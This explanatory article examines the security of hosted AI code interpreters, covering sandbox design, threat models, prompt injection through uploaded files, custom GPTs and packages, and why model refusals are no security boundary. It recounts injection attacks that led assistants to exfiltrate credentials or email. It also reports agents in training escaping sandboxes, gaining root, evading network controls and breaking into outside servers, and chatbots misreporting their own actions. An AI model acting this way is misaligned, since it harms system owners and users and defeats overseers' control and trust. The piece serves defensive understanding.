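# The security of hosted AI code interpreters: how researchers test the sandbox behind a chatbot

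## What happens when a chatbot runs code?

A hosted code interpreter is a service that runs code for a chatbot on the provider's computers, not the user's. The user asks for something in plain language, the chatbot's model writes a program to do it, the service runs the program, and the model reads the output and replies. OpenAI added such a service to ChatGPT in 2023 as Code Interpreter and later renamed it Advanced Data Analysis. Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot have similar services. Typical jobs are adding up a column of figures, drawing a chart or converting a file.

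The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should contain it even if it is hostile. A provider needs one because the model writes each program when a user asks, so the provider cannot know beforehand what the code will do. Security researchers test these sandboxes, mostly from the inside. How serious a finding is depends a good deal on which parts of the chatbot are in the sandbox.

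Language models need help with arithmetic because they produce text one likely token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, which is a poor way to do long division. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, written by Park for the security company Trend Micro, explains that running code makes up for this weakness. In *From fork() to Fleet*, OpenAI engineer Bhardwaj (2026) recalls that early ChatGPT was unreliable at counting the letter r in "strawberry", which one line of Python can do. Developers now use the same arrangement to train models. The model requests a run, software executes the code, a grader scores the result, and the model is adjusted based on the score. This teaches the model when to use code and how to write code that works.

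### One spreadsheet, from upload to answer

Suppose a supplier sends a buyer a spreadsheet with one row per order. The buyer uploads it to a chatbot and asks for the average order value. The sheet lists 412 orders worth $98,880 in total, so the right answer is $240.

The provider starts a sandbox, if the conversation does not have one yet, and copies the file into it. According to the University of Maine System's *ChatGPT*, a guide for staff and students, ChatGPT reads the first several rows before the user asks a question, to identify the column names and the kind of data in each. The model uses this preview to identify the column with the order totals.

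When the buyer asks the question, the model can't run a calculation itself because it only produces text. Instead, it writes a few lines of Python that open the file, add up the column and divide by the number of rows, in a format that marks them as code to run rather than a reply to the buyer. The provider's software that passes code from the model to the sandbox and results back is called the orchestrator (Bhardwaj calls it the "harness"). It recognises the format and sends the code to the sandbox, where Python runs it and prints 240. The orchestrator adds that output to the conversation as text, and the model reads it and replies that the average order is worth $240.

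The model often needs more than one try. If the supplier typed "n/a" in one of the cells, the program may stop with an error. The error message goes back to the model by the same route, and the model rewrites the code and runs it again. Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter* describes this loop as the core of the tool. The sandbox also keeps its state between runs. When the buyer asks for the average without cancelled orders, the table is already in memory and the model only has to write the new filter. The buyer can view or download charts and edited spreadsheets as files.

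None of this requires an internet connection. OpenAI's developer documentation includes a smaller example of the same job with the network switched off. The sandbox receives a file containing the numbers 10, 20 and 30, Python writes their total to a second file, and the developer's application downloads that second file.

### What sits inside the sandbox

Only part of the chatbot is in there with the spreadsheet.

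| Item | Where it sits | What code in the sandbox can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the uploaded spreadsheet | Inside | Read, change or delete it |
| Python and other language runtimes | Inside | Use them freely |
| The provider's helper programs, which receive code and files | Inside | Talk to them, and in ChatGPT's case in 2024 read their source |
| The orchestrator | Outside | Return output and files to it |
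| The model | Outside | Influence it through the text of the output |
| The conversation and the chatbot's memory of the user | Outside | Nothing directly |
| Connected mail, calendar and online files | Outside | Nothing directly |

The last two rows matter most to a user, and for ChatGPT the evidence for them is fairly good. In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, the software developer Willison (2026) describes asking ChatGPT in January 2026 to list all its tools. It listed read-only tools for searching Gmail, Google Calendar and contacts, and others for web search and memory, all separate from the tool that runs commands in the sandbox. A model's list of its own tools can be wrong, but when Willison tested one of them, a file downloader, it worked as described. In *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, Shlok (2026) found the same division in a newer OpenAI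 product. The computer that runs the code holds no raw transcripts of past conversations, and the agent has to request excerpts from a separate service.

The model itself can bring outside text into the sandbox. If the buyer asks whether the supplier's prices match a quote in an email, the model reads the email through the mail tool and may then copy the figures, or the whole message, into the next program it runs there. A file that the user attaches from Google Drive is also copied into the sandbox. The code works on the copy, and the original stays in Drive.

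### Some computing terms

The sandbox looks like an ordinary Linux computer to a program running inside it. A running program is called a process. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, disks and network connections. To open a file or send data, a process has to make a request to the kernel, known as a system call.

Each process runs under a user account. An ordinary account can change its own files and little else, while the root account has full rights inside the system. Bhardwaj distinguishes two kinds of escalation. A program running as root can read secrets such as stored keys, but it still has to go through the kernel. Code that exploits a kernel flaw can also read the memory of other processes.

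A sandbox runs on a physical or virtual machine called the host. Having root access in the sandbox does not mean having it on the host. Many sandboxes are containers, which are groups of processes that have a restricted view of the system but still share the host's kernel. Stronger designs put a second kernel, or a program that does a kernel's work, between the code and the host.

A session is the period during which the provider keeps one sandbox and its files for one user or conversation. Session boundaries also matter for security. An early version of ChatGPT's interpreter had a bug that let separate chats by the same user share a data folder. OpenAI seemed to have fixed it by June 2024. The blog post *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* (2024) describes a test with two simultaneous chats, in which a file written in one did not appear in the other.

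Prompt injection is text in a document or web page that a model follows as if it were its user's instruction. In the spreadsheet example, the supplier, or someone who tampered with the file, could put a sentence in a cell telling the model to do something the buyer never asked for. The model receives the cell and the buyer's question as text in the same conversation, and it may act on both.

### ChatGPT's environment in 2024

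OpenAI has published little about how its sandbox is built, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who had ChatGPT inspect the sandbox from inside. Park did this for Trend Micro in tests from June to December 2024. When a conversation required running code or uploading a file, OpenAI's systems launched a container built with Docker, a common tool, and running Debian 12, a standard version of Linux. Kubernetes, software that starts and stops containers across many machines, managed the container.

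The container held a small web server, which ChatGPT's own servers contacted to deliver files, collect files or run code. The web server passed the code to a Jupyter kernel and returned the output over the same connection. A Jupyter kernel is a program that keeps a Python session open between requests, which is why the buyer's table is still in memory for the second question. It is unrelated to the operating system's kernel. Park inferred the part of the design outside the container from the functions of the web server inside it.

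*Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system*, written in June 2024, describes the same layout. The sandbox had two processors and one gigabyte of memory, and everything in it ran under an ordinary user account. The web application's largest file had about 650 lines, and the application accepted uploads of up to one gigabyte. ChatGPT's systems could connect to the web server, but every attempt to connect from the sandbox to anything else failed. The web server ran under the same account as the user's code, so that code could read the server's source and edit its files. The edits had no effect, because restarting the server reset the whole environment and erased them.

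One of Park's tests followed the same path as the buyer's spreadsheet. In June 2024, an uploaded Excel file containing a hyperlink made the Jupyter kernel fail when it tried to read the file. The web server mishandled the error and sent ChatGPT's servers an unexpected response, so the user saw a generic message that didn't explain the cause. A fix in December 2024 improved the validation and error handling. Park warns that attackers could use weaknesses of this class to inject malicious content or extract data, but this test produced only a failed upload and an unhelpful message.

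### What changed in 2026

Willison found that by January 2026 ChatGPT could run shell commands directly, instead of only through Python, and could run programs in ten more languages, including JavaScript, Go and C++. The new features also worked in a free account. Willison could not find any OpenAI documentation for them.

The sandbox still could not make outbound network requests, but material could enter it by two controlled routes. The standard installers for Python and JavaScript packages worked because settings in the sandbox pointed them at a proxy inside OpenAI's network, which supplied copies of public packages. A separate download tool could save a file from the public web in the sandbox, but only if the file's address had already appeared in the conversation. So if the buyer asked for a comparison with official price statistics, the model could find the file by web search, have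 the download tool fetch it, and analyse it alongside the supplier's sheet, without the code having general internet access.

ChatGPT still blocked outside connections in ordinary conversations that summer. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, a help page that was current in August 2026, states that the Python environment cannot make external web requests. A user's report from July, *ChatGPT 5.6 uses the offline Python/shell sandbox to do HTTP requests*, describes the model repeatedly trying to fetch web pages from inside the sandbox, failing each time because the sandbox could not look up any outside address, and then using web search instead. In one case the activity log recorded the model as having read a page it had just failed to reach, so a chatbot's own account of what its sandbox can do is weak evidence. Package installation appeared to have stopped working by the end of August,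 according to *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026), The AI Wire's summary of later tests by Willison.

The larger change came on July 9, 2026, when OpenAI launched a second product, ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks. Its cloud version runs code in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, where Shlok found up to eight processors and 20 gigabytes of memory. Files persist from one task to the next, and an agent can open the working folders of other tasks if the user tells it to. The AI Wire reports that the code can also reach the internet, apparently without restriction by default. The web browser is a separate service, which keeps the user's logged-in sessions away from the machine where the code runs. Chat and Work were still separate modes in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, so a claim about "ChatGPT's sandbox" needs to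 specify the date and mode. For example, code working on the buyer's spreadsheet could reach the internet in Work but not in Chat.

Outbound access is on by default in the sandboxes that developers rent from OpenAI for their own applications, but developers can turn it off or limit it to at most 100 named hosts.

### Running code is the purpose

A hosted code interpreter lets anyone with an account run any code on the provider's server, which would be a serious security failure in most other systems. The sandbox exists so that the provider can allow this. In 2024 OpenAI left a note in the sandbox telling curious users that "it's expected that you can see and modify files on this system". *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system*, a blogger's account of several sessions spent exploring the sandbox, reported no real vulnerabilities and concluded that the service was "Working as intended".

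Providers plan on this basis. Bhardwaj says all code from a model should be treated as untrusted, both because it may be malicious and because an overzealous agent might try to become root to finish its task. The risk depends on what the code can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, a page for developers, warns that such code can access whatever files, credentials and network connections its environment offers. A program that lists the files in its own sandbox hasn't breached the provider's isolation, but one that reads another customer's files or changes files on the host has.

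Park also takes seriously a case in between, in which prompt injection can put someone else's code into the user's own sandbox. Park describes a program that arrives this way and runs in the background for the rest of the session, which can last several hours. It replaces the links in every document the user uploads with links to malicious sites. Although the program never leaves the sandbox, the user gets back altered documents and may well forward them to colleagues.

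## Who might attack through a code interpreter, and whom would they harm?

A threat model is a list of who might attack a system, how they would get in and what they could damage. For a hosted code interpreter, the possible attackers include the user and the chatbot's own model. In the table below, a tenant is one of several customers whose work runs on the same provider's infrastructure.

| Attacker | Way in | Victim | What is at risk |
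|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Asks the chatbot to run code | The provider and other tenants | The host, the provider's internal code, other tenants' data, computing time |
| The author of a document the user uploads | Prompt injection in the file | The user | Session files, conversation content, connected accounts |
| The builder of a customised chatbot | Instructions or files built into the chatbot | The user | Session files, conversation content, connected accounts |
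| The supplier of a compromised software package | Code that runs when the sandbox installs or loads the package | The user, and the provider if many sandboxes use the package | Session files, any credentials in the sandbox |
| The model, acting against its instructions | Code it writes to finish a task | Whoever owns the systems it reaches | The host, internal services, credentials |

The table leaves out two kinds of attacker who have easier ways to reach data. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, includes insiders at the cloud provider or the developer, whose privileged access lets them read or change data without attacking the sandbox. Someone who has taken over a user's account also has little need to attack the sandbox. According to Park in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities*, such a person can read the victim's conversations and the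 chatbot's memory directly, and can take the uploaded files if the session is still open.

### Attacks by the user and attacks on the user

Users who attack their own sandbox gain little inside it, because the files there are already theirs. Anything else they might want is outside, on the provider's machines. But if an outsider gets code into somebody else's sandbox, that code can do damage without escaping, because the victim's files are in there with it. Strong isolation therefore protects the provider and other tenants from a hostile user, but it does much less for a user whose sandbox is running an outsider's code.

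Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the hosted version of Claude mainly from the provider's side. The code runs on Anthropic's servers, so the company has to protect its own infrastructure and protect tenants from one another. Most of the security work before launch was therefore conventional, such as configuring networks and setting up authentication between internal services.

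OpenAI has separate programmes for the two kinds of attack, both of which reward outside researchers for reporting flaws. In July 2024 it excluded reports of code running in the researcher's own sandbox, which it called "an intended product feature", and asked for proof that the code had run somewhere else. A later programme covers attacks on users (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts reports in which an attacker's text takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The attack must work at least half the time, but it does not have to involve escaping from a sandbox.

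Whether a user is the attacker or the victim depends on who wrote the instruction, and that is not always the person who sent it. In February 2026, as part of an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work. The employee gave it to Claude Code, a product that runs on the user's own computer. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and in 24 runs Claude sent stored cloud credentials to an outside server. The employee was the victim, but the model had little reason to treat the request as an attack because it came from a legitimate user.

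Code alone reveals little about its purpose. Suppose the buyer with the spreadsheet also uploads a rival supplier's price list. At the rival's prices, the average order would cost $235 instead of $240. A short program then raises every price in the rival's file by 5 percent. The buyer might have asked for this because the rival's goods carry a 5 percent import duty, in which case the comparison correctly shows $246.75 against $240.

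Suppose instead that there is no duty and the first supplier has hidden an instruction in a cell of the original spreadsheet. The model follows it and writes the same program. The buyer sees the same two figures, stays with the first supplier and pays an extra $5 per order, or $2,060 over 412 orders.

Both programs edit a file that sandboxed code is allowed to edit. They don't communicate with outside systems or access the host. Neither harms the provider, and an inspector who saw only the code could not tell which one was the fraud.

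### What an attacker could take or damage

Session files are the most exposed because they are in the sandbox with the code. Park argues that attackers don't usually target the sandbox's own code and data, since these contain nothing sensitive. They would rather steal the user's documents and conversations, or alter the documents, as Park's link-replacing program does.

Code in the interpreter can reach conversation content only after the model copies it into a program. An attacker can plant an instruction telling the model to do so.

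Credentials are the keys, passwords and tokens that let a program act on someone's behalf. Anthropic advises keeping them out of the sandbox so that no attacker, whether a user, an outsider or the model, can steal them from it. Developers who rent a sandbox from a cloud provider may also have to consider an execution role, a cloud identity whose permissions the code can use.

Keeping credentials out does not stop an attacker from misusing them through the model. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the security company Check Point planted an instruction that made ChatGPT fetch email from a victim's connected Gmail account and pass it to another ChatGPT account. The attacker never had the victim's password. The amount of data at risk depended on what the victim had allowed ChatGPT to access.

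That attack also crossed the boundary between tenants. The sandboxes of different accounts could all reach one internal package service, where one sandbox could leave data for another to read. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes Check Point's comparison of the service to a "shared clipboard". The flaw was serious, but a planted instruction first had to make the victim's session leave data on the service, so one customer could not browse another's files at will. OpenAI has since shut down that copy of the service.

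An attacker who controls the host may be able to reach every sandbox on it. gVisor is a program that handles a sandboxed program's system calls so that few reach the host's kernel. Its documentation, *Security Model*, describes several routes to the host. Some use flaws in the kernel or the processor. Others need no extra rights inside the sandbox, because the code can reach a badly secured service over the network. If the sandbox contains some of the provider's internal code, an attacker may be able to take it without escaping. Lupin & Holmes' *We hacked Google's A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* (2025) reports such a case with Google's chatbot.

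Computing time is the easiest thing to take, since the service is meant to provide it. Chua (2025), in *Running in CIRCLE?*, sent seven OpenAI and Google models 1,260 requests designed to use a lot of processor time, memory or disk, and let the resulting code run. OpenAI's o4-mini completed 70.2 percent of them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65.1 percent timed out, partly because Google stopped code after 30 seconds.

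These figures do not show that anyone else's service slowed down. Chua kept the requests within the usual sandbox limits, such as one or two gigabytes of memory, so a completed request may have used no more of the provider's resources than a demanding but legitimate one.

A developer who has built an application on the interpreter may also have to pay for an attack. OpenAI charged about $0.03 per session at the time, so a user who opened 10,000 sessions through the application would add about $300 to the developer's bill. Chua notes that developers often can't see how much of the provider's resources their users' code consumes.

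### Code execution comes with the account

In an ordinary intrusion, the attacker starts outside the system and has to find a flaw that lets them run code on it. This is usually the hard step, and defenders put much of their effort into preventing it. An attacker using a hosted code interpreter doesn't need such a flaw, because they can open an account and ask the chatbot to run their code.

In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can already run commands in a container, because for AI agents this ability is "granted by design rather than obtained through exploitation". Their benchmark, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures whether the attacker can get from the container to the host.

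Threat lists written for other software can mislead when applied to hosted interpreters. *LLM in the Middle* counts it as an attack when someone sends an application a malicious problem and the model answers with code. That makes sense for an application that runs the code on its own server without a sandbox, but in a hosted interpreter the same sequence is an ordinary request.

Some common warning signs are also less useful for detecting attacks in a code interpreter. An unknown program starting on a payroll server is suspicious, but nearly every program in a code interpreter is new, and many open all the files they can find because the user wants those files analysed. If a provider raised an alarm for each new program, it would flag almost every customer.

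Unlike the user, someone attacking through a document must first get their text in front of the model, and the model must act on it. If it does, the attacker has the same access to the sandbox as the user and can reach files in the session without escaping the sandbox.

### Documents, customised chatbots and packages

Earlier research on prompt injection mostly assumed the attacker controlled either the user's question or a web page the model retrieved. *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (2025) looks instead at uploaded files, whose text becomes part of the model's input. The attacker needs only a plausible reason to send the victim a file, not access to the victim's account. Rubrik Zero Labs, the research group of the security company Rubrik, demonstrated this with a Word document containing instructions invisible to a human reader. When an employee uploaded it for an ordinary task, the assistant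 ran the attacker's code.

An attack on the user can then become an attack on the provider. In the same research, Rubrik Zero Labs escaped the victim's sandbox in Microsoft's Copilot, reached the host, and from there found a path to the victim's Microsoft 365 data. A provider therefore can't assume that everyone trying to escape a sandbox signed up for the service to do so.

The builder of a customised chatbot can attack users more reliably. OpenAI lets people package instructions, reference files and connections to other services as a "GPT", which others can use like the ordinary chatbot. The builder's instructions are present from the first message, so the builder doesn't need to get the user to upload anything. Officially, builders cannot see what users say to their GPTs, but Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a demonstration GPT,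 presented as a doctor, that sent a patient's details to its builder.

The bug that once let a user's separate chats share files was more dangerous because of these GPTs. According to the security blog Embrace The Red, each user had one sandbox, shared by ChatGPT and every GPT they opened. If someone uploaded a spreadsheet of personal finances to ChatGPT and then tried a stranger's GPT, that GPT could read or overwrite the spreadsheet.

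Builders who put private documents in a GPT could also be victims. When the GPT first ran code, the service copied the GPT's reference files into a sandbox shared with the user's other GPTs, which could then read them. OpenAI fixed the flaw in May 2024, about six months after receiving the report.

The supplier of a software package can attack without manipulating the model. Programs rely on packages written by others, and a compromised package runs its supplier's code as soon as the sandbox installs or loads it. This can happen even when the user asks only for a chart and the model writes a harmless program to draw it.

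Anthropic warns that anything an agent brings in from outside carries two risks, malicious code and text that works as a prompt injection. Pinning a package's version, checking its signature and reading its source help against malicious code, but they don't address an instruction in the package's documentation, which the model may read to learn how to use the package.

A package can also be safe when it arrives and become dangerous later through no fault of its supplier. Park warns that code already running in ChatGPT's sandbox could tamper with the Python modules that the provider's helper programs load.

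### When the model is the attacker

A model can attack its surroundings without a hostile person telling it to. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task. It notes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

The most serious documented case began in May 2026, when an OpenAI agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. It could not open them because it had no internet access. According to OpenAI, the agent tried to get a connection by breaking into the internal package service, one of the few systems it could reach. It failed, but by May 26 other agents had succeeded.

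In July, an agent taking a cybersecurity test obtained root on the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. A second agent did the same, and when OpenAI's network controls blocked its attempt to reach the internet, it got around them through the package service. Agents then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because they expected to find answers to the test there. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

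During the incident, an agent also acted as the compromised supplier by replacing a trusted container image, the template for new containers, with one it controlled. Any test container that used the replacement would have run the agent's code, but OpenAI found no evidence that any container used it.

All this happened in OpenAI's research systems, not in ChatGPT. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it found no effect on customer data. In later tests, running the models with ChatGPT's own orchestrator and standing instructions could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This reduction comes from changing the model's behavior, so the sandbox still has to contain any attacks the model does attempt.

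## Why is a model's refusal to run code not a security boundary?

Two controls protect the provider's machines from harmful requests. The first is the safety layer, which consists of the model's trained refusals and any filters that screen a request or its code before it runs. It works on text and depends on what the request or program appears to be for. The second is the sandbox, which limits what a running program can do, whatever its purpose. If the sandbox has no route to the internet, a program that uploads stolen files will fail, and so will one that looks up today's exchange rate.

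A security boundary is a line that code cannot cross unless the mechanism enforcing it has a flaw, and the sandbox is meant to be one. For its own products, Anthropic distinguishes controls on the environment, which set a hard limit on what an agent can reach, from controls on the model, which shape "only what the agent tends to do".

| | Safety layer | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| What it acts on | The text of the request and the code | Files, network connections, memory, processor time |
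| When it acts | Before the code runs | While the code runs |
| The same input twice | May get different verdicts | Meets the same limits |
| How it fails | A harmful request looks harmless, or the model misjudges it | The software has a flaw, or a setting allows too much |
| What a repair does | Lowers the failure rate | Closes that route |
| What it cannot stop | Harm it fails to recognise | Misuse of things the code is allowed to touch |

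The argument against relying on refusals has three premises:

1. Nobody can, in general, work out what a program will do by reading it.
2. A model's judgement of a request can change from one attempt to the next.
3. An attacker can usually try again.

If these hold, some harmful programs will eventually get past the safety layer. The sandbox, or a check outside it, therefore has to prevent anything that must never happen, such as one customer's code reading another customer's files.

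### Can a checker tell what a program will do?

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

This result rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a checker can be safe without always being right if it rejects any program it cannot show to be safe. *SeqMaestro* (2026) describes a DNA sequence analysis tool that treats model-written code roughly this way. It allows imports only from a short list, refuses several powerful built-in functions and discards any program that fails the check. This is practical because the tool needs only one narrow kind of program. Even so, its developers say the checks only make accidental or casual misuse difficult, and that defending against a determined adversary calls for an isolated process.

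A general-purpose interpreter can't be that strict, because its users want charts, file conversions and much else. What a program does also depends on the data it reads. For example, a forecast might repeat each of the buyer's 412 orders once for every month it covers, and read the number of months from a cell in the spreadsheet. If the cell contains 12, the table has 4,944 rows. If the supplier has typed 12,000,000, the same program tries to build almost five billion rows, far too many for the one gigabyte of memory that ChatGPT's sandbox had in 2024. A reviewer could read every line of the program and miss this, but a memory limit would still stop the program.

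Filters on code have also failed in practice. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the company's red team, which attacks NVIDIA's own systems to find flaws, tested an internal analytics tool. The tool was built on PandasAI, a library that turns questions about data into Python code and runs it. The library filtered the code first, but the tool had no sandbox, so when the team got code past the filter, they could run commands on the application's machine.

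NVIDIA reported the problem in June 2024. The library's maintainers blocked the reported route in July, and in November NVIDIA showed them others that still worked. The maintainers have since released an extension that runs the code in a container. They also added a check in which a model reviews the code, but NVIDIA believes that check can also be bypassed.

### Does a model give the same verdict twice?

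Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models 20 times each, varying the temperature and the random seed. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests did not get the same verdict all 20 times. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token, the verdict changed for 5 to 12 percent of requests.

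Those figures overstate the problem somewhat. Larsen used three verdicts (refusal, partial help and full help), so a change didn't always mean a refusal had turned into full compliance. Another model did the grading, and some of the changes came from that model grading inconsistently. The four models tested were also small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

The changes were most common where the rules were unclear. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 verdicts agreed. By that measure, 89 percent of requests involving copyright were unstable, compared with 22 percent of those about hacking and none of those about self-harm. Code interpreters get many unclear requests, since the same program can be a load test or an attack.

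For large commercial models the evidence is less direct. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 61 malicious coding requests, ten times each, without the extra filters it may add in its products. The model refused 89 percent of the time, according to its July 2026 system card, a report on its safety tests. This average doesn't show whether the model responds inconsistently to the same request, because always refusing 54 requests and never refusing the other seven would produce nearly the same figure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, published that September, reports scores of 83.6 percent for Opus 5 and 90.3 percent for the newer Mythos 5.1 on an updated version of the test.

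The argument mostly holds even if a model is perfectly consistent, because an attacker who found one harmful request that it wrongly allowed could use that request every time.

### How much does trying again help?

If every try has the same chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This formula overestimated the attacker's success in Anthropic's tests of Opus 5. An automated attacker had 200 tries at planting an instruction in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.56 percent of all tries succeeded. At that rate, the formula gives a 67 percent chance of at least one success per scenario, or about 27 of the 40 scenarios. The attacker succeeded at least once in only 13.

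So the successes were concentrated in certain scenarios, and the formula overstates the attacker's chance of success. Still, a failure rate of about one in 180 per try amounted to one in three per scenario.

This test favoured the attacker, who had practised on the same scenarios with earlier models. Anthropic points out that a real attacker usually doesn't know the target system and risks detection with each new attempt. A provider can also suspend an account that keeps making forbidden requests.

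Suspending accounts does little against a malicious document, because the attacker can send it to many people, and each recipient's chatbot gives the attack another chance to work. Anthropic also reports results from the security company Gray Swan's benchmark, which builds on a public attack competition analysed by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). A single planted instruction succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2 percent of cases and against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol in 3.1 percent. At those rates, if 1,000 people gave the document to their chatbots, the attack would succeed about twice with Opus 5 and about 31 times with GPT 5.6 Sol.

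A refusal that can be bypassed may be tolerable when the risk is a minor nuisance, but not when it is access to other customers' files. Researchers have got Microsoft's Copilot to run code it had refused to run, and after that the outcome depended on the sandbox and the systems around it.

Sandboxes can fail too. In its September system card, Anthropic says an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, an incident the company rated as low severity. But a flaw like that is in a specific part of the sandbox, and fixing it closes that route to every later program. Retraining a model to refuse more often doesn't guarantee that any route is closed.

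Human approval isn't a firm boundary either. Claude Code originally asked users for permission before each risky step, and Anthropic found that they approved about 93 percent of the requests.

### What CIRCLE measured

Chua's resource-heavy requests come from CIRCLE, a benchmark published in July 2025 that directly tested refusals in hosted interpreters. Sixty of the 1,260 requests openly ask for a heavy load, and the other 1,200 give a plausible reason for it. A separate model, GPT-4.1, sorted the results into six outcomes. The table below combines two of these and shows all figures as percentages of requests.

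| Model | Refused | Suggested a safer task or asked for details | Wrong or simplified code | Completed | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5 | 20.2 | 18.7 | 43.7 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.6 | 39.2 | 6.3 | 38.2 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.0 | 26.9 | 10.8 | 40.5 | 20.9 |
| o4-mini | 7.1 | 2.0 | 8.5 | 70.2 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6 | 15.8 | 37.9 | 16.4 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.0 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 20.3 | 53.0 |
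| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8 | 2.1 | 8.3 | 19.8 | 65.1 |

The model that refused most often, o4-mini, also completed the most requests. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, timeouts ended nearly 14 times as many requests as refusals did. A time limit such as Google's is a quota, and it does not depend on how the model assesses the request.

The model o4-mini refused 7.4 percent of the requests that came with a plausible reason and almost none of the open ones. This doesn't support Chua's conclusion that a plausible reason substantially weakens the models' defences.

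A more basic objection to CIRCLE is that many of its requests are legitimate heavy work. In one example, the model calculates the largest table that fits in about two gigabytes, builds it and reports its size. An engineer might well want to know that, so a low refusal rate on such requests isn't necessarily a fault. Quotas suit this problem better than refusals because they give every user the same allowance without anyone guessing at motives, and they also stop an honest user's runaway program. However, a 30-second limit also cuts off legitimate long jobs.

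The CIRCLE figures are out of date, because OpenAI and Google have both released several generations of models since, and newer tests measure different things. For *CIBER*, Ba, Li and Li (2026) ran 25 risky tasks on two interpreters that users host themselves, then inspected the container for changes. The newest of their six models, GPT-5-mini, rejected 22.5 percent of the attacks, and 48 percent succeeded. Across all six models, the same tasks succeeded 48.4 percent of the time with one wording and 62.5 percent with another, as one would expect if the models were judging requests by their wording. But one of the tasks is just to list the files in a folder, which a hosted interpreter should do for anyone who asks, so the objection to CIRCLE applies here too.

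The difference between CIRCLE's 7.1 percent and Anthropic's 89 percent is not evidence of progress, because Anthropic's requests were for things like malware, which a model has a much clearer reason to refuse. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed 13 sets of malicious coding requests, including CIRCLE, and concluded that refusal rates from different sets are not directly comparable. None of the 13 reported a standard measure of how well its graders agreed with one another.

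Young and Moody also cite their own unpublished tests of 13 coding models. Each model refused questions about a harmful subject more often than requests for a program that would do the harm, with gaps ranging from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. If the same is true of the models behind hosted interpreters, their refusals of harmful questions are weak evidence that they will refuse to write harmful code.

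### What refusals are good for

A good safety layer makes attacks harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a way past the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to find a way past the later model's. That will put off many casual attackers. But the institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, and biological misuse is among the most heavily defended subjects. Safeguards against other kinds of harmful request were often much easier to get past.

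Refusals matter most against prompt injection, where the sandbox does little to protect the user but the model may notice the planted instruction. In the coding test with 200 tries per scenario, the older Opus 4.8 followed the planted instruction in 7.03 percent of tries, compared with 0.56 percent for Opus 5. A filter that inspects incoming text before the model acts on it reduced the Opus 5 rate to 0.18 percent and the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded from 13 to four.

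A refusal also creates a record. If one account keeps making forbidden requests, or the same hidden instruction turns up in many sessions, the provider can investigate. But Anthropic notes that when a planted instruction succeeds in sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

Stricter refusals can interfere with legitimate work. In Anthropic's July tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.4 percent of malicious coding requests and Opus 5 refused 89 percent, but Sonnet 5 completed only 91.6 percent of the permitted security tasks, compared with 99.8 percent for Opus 5. A provider that relied on refusals instead of a sandbox would probably have to turn away many more honest users.

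### Asking the model about its own sandbox

A model's description of its sandbox is weak evidence, mainly because the model has access only to text, such as its system prompt, the code it wrote and that code's output.

If the buyer's sandbox has outbound access and a charting package in it has been tampered with, the package could send a copy of the spreadsheet to a stranger while the program prints 240 as usual. If the buyer then asks whether the file has left the sandbox, the model will probably answer no, because it has only the code and the number, and neither shows a transfer.

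ChatGPT has denied that data had left its sandbox when it had. A model can also be wrong about its tools if the provider has changed them since it was trained. Instructions from whoever deploys the model can also affect its answers. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 more often follows instructions to state things it knows to be false than other recent Claude models do, when it judges the harm to be low.

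Ba and colleagues warn that an agent may reply that it can't do something but run the code anyway, so they checked files and running processes instead of relying on its reply. A provider can check its network logs and the orchestrator's record of the code it sent. Outside researchers usually have neither, but they can treat the model's answer as a lead, as Willison did with ChatGPT's list of its tools.

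## How do containers, gVisor and microVMs hold code in?

To read the buyer's spreadsheet, Python must first open the file with a system call. The kernel that handles the call finds the file, checks that the program may read it, and returns a file descriptor, a number the program uses to refer to the open file in later calls. Containers, gVisor and microVMs each send the system call to different code, so an attacker would need different flaws to reach the host.

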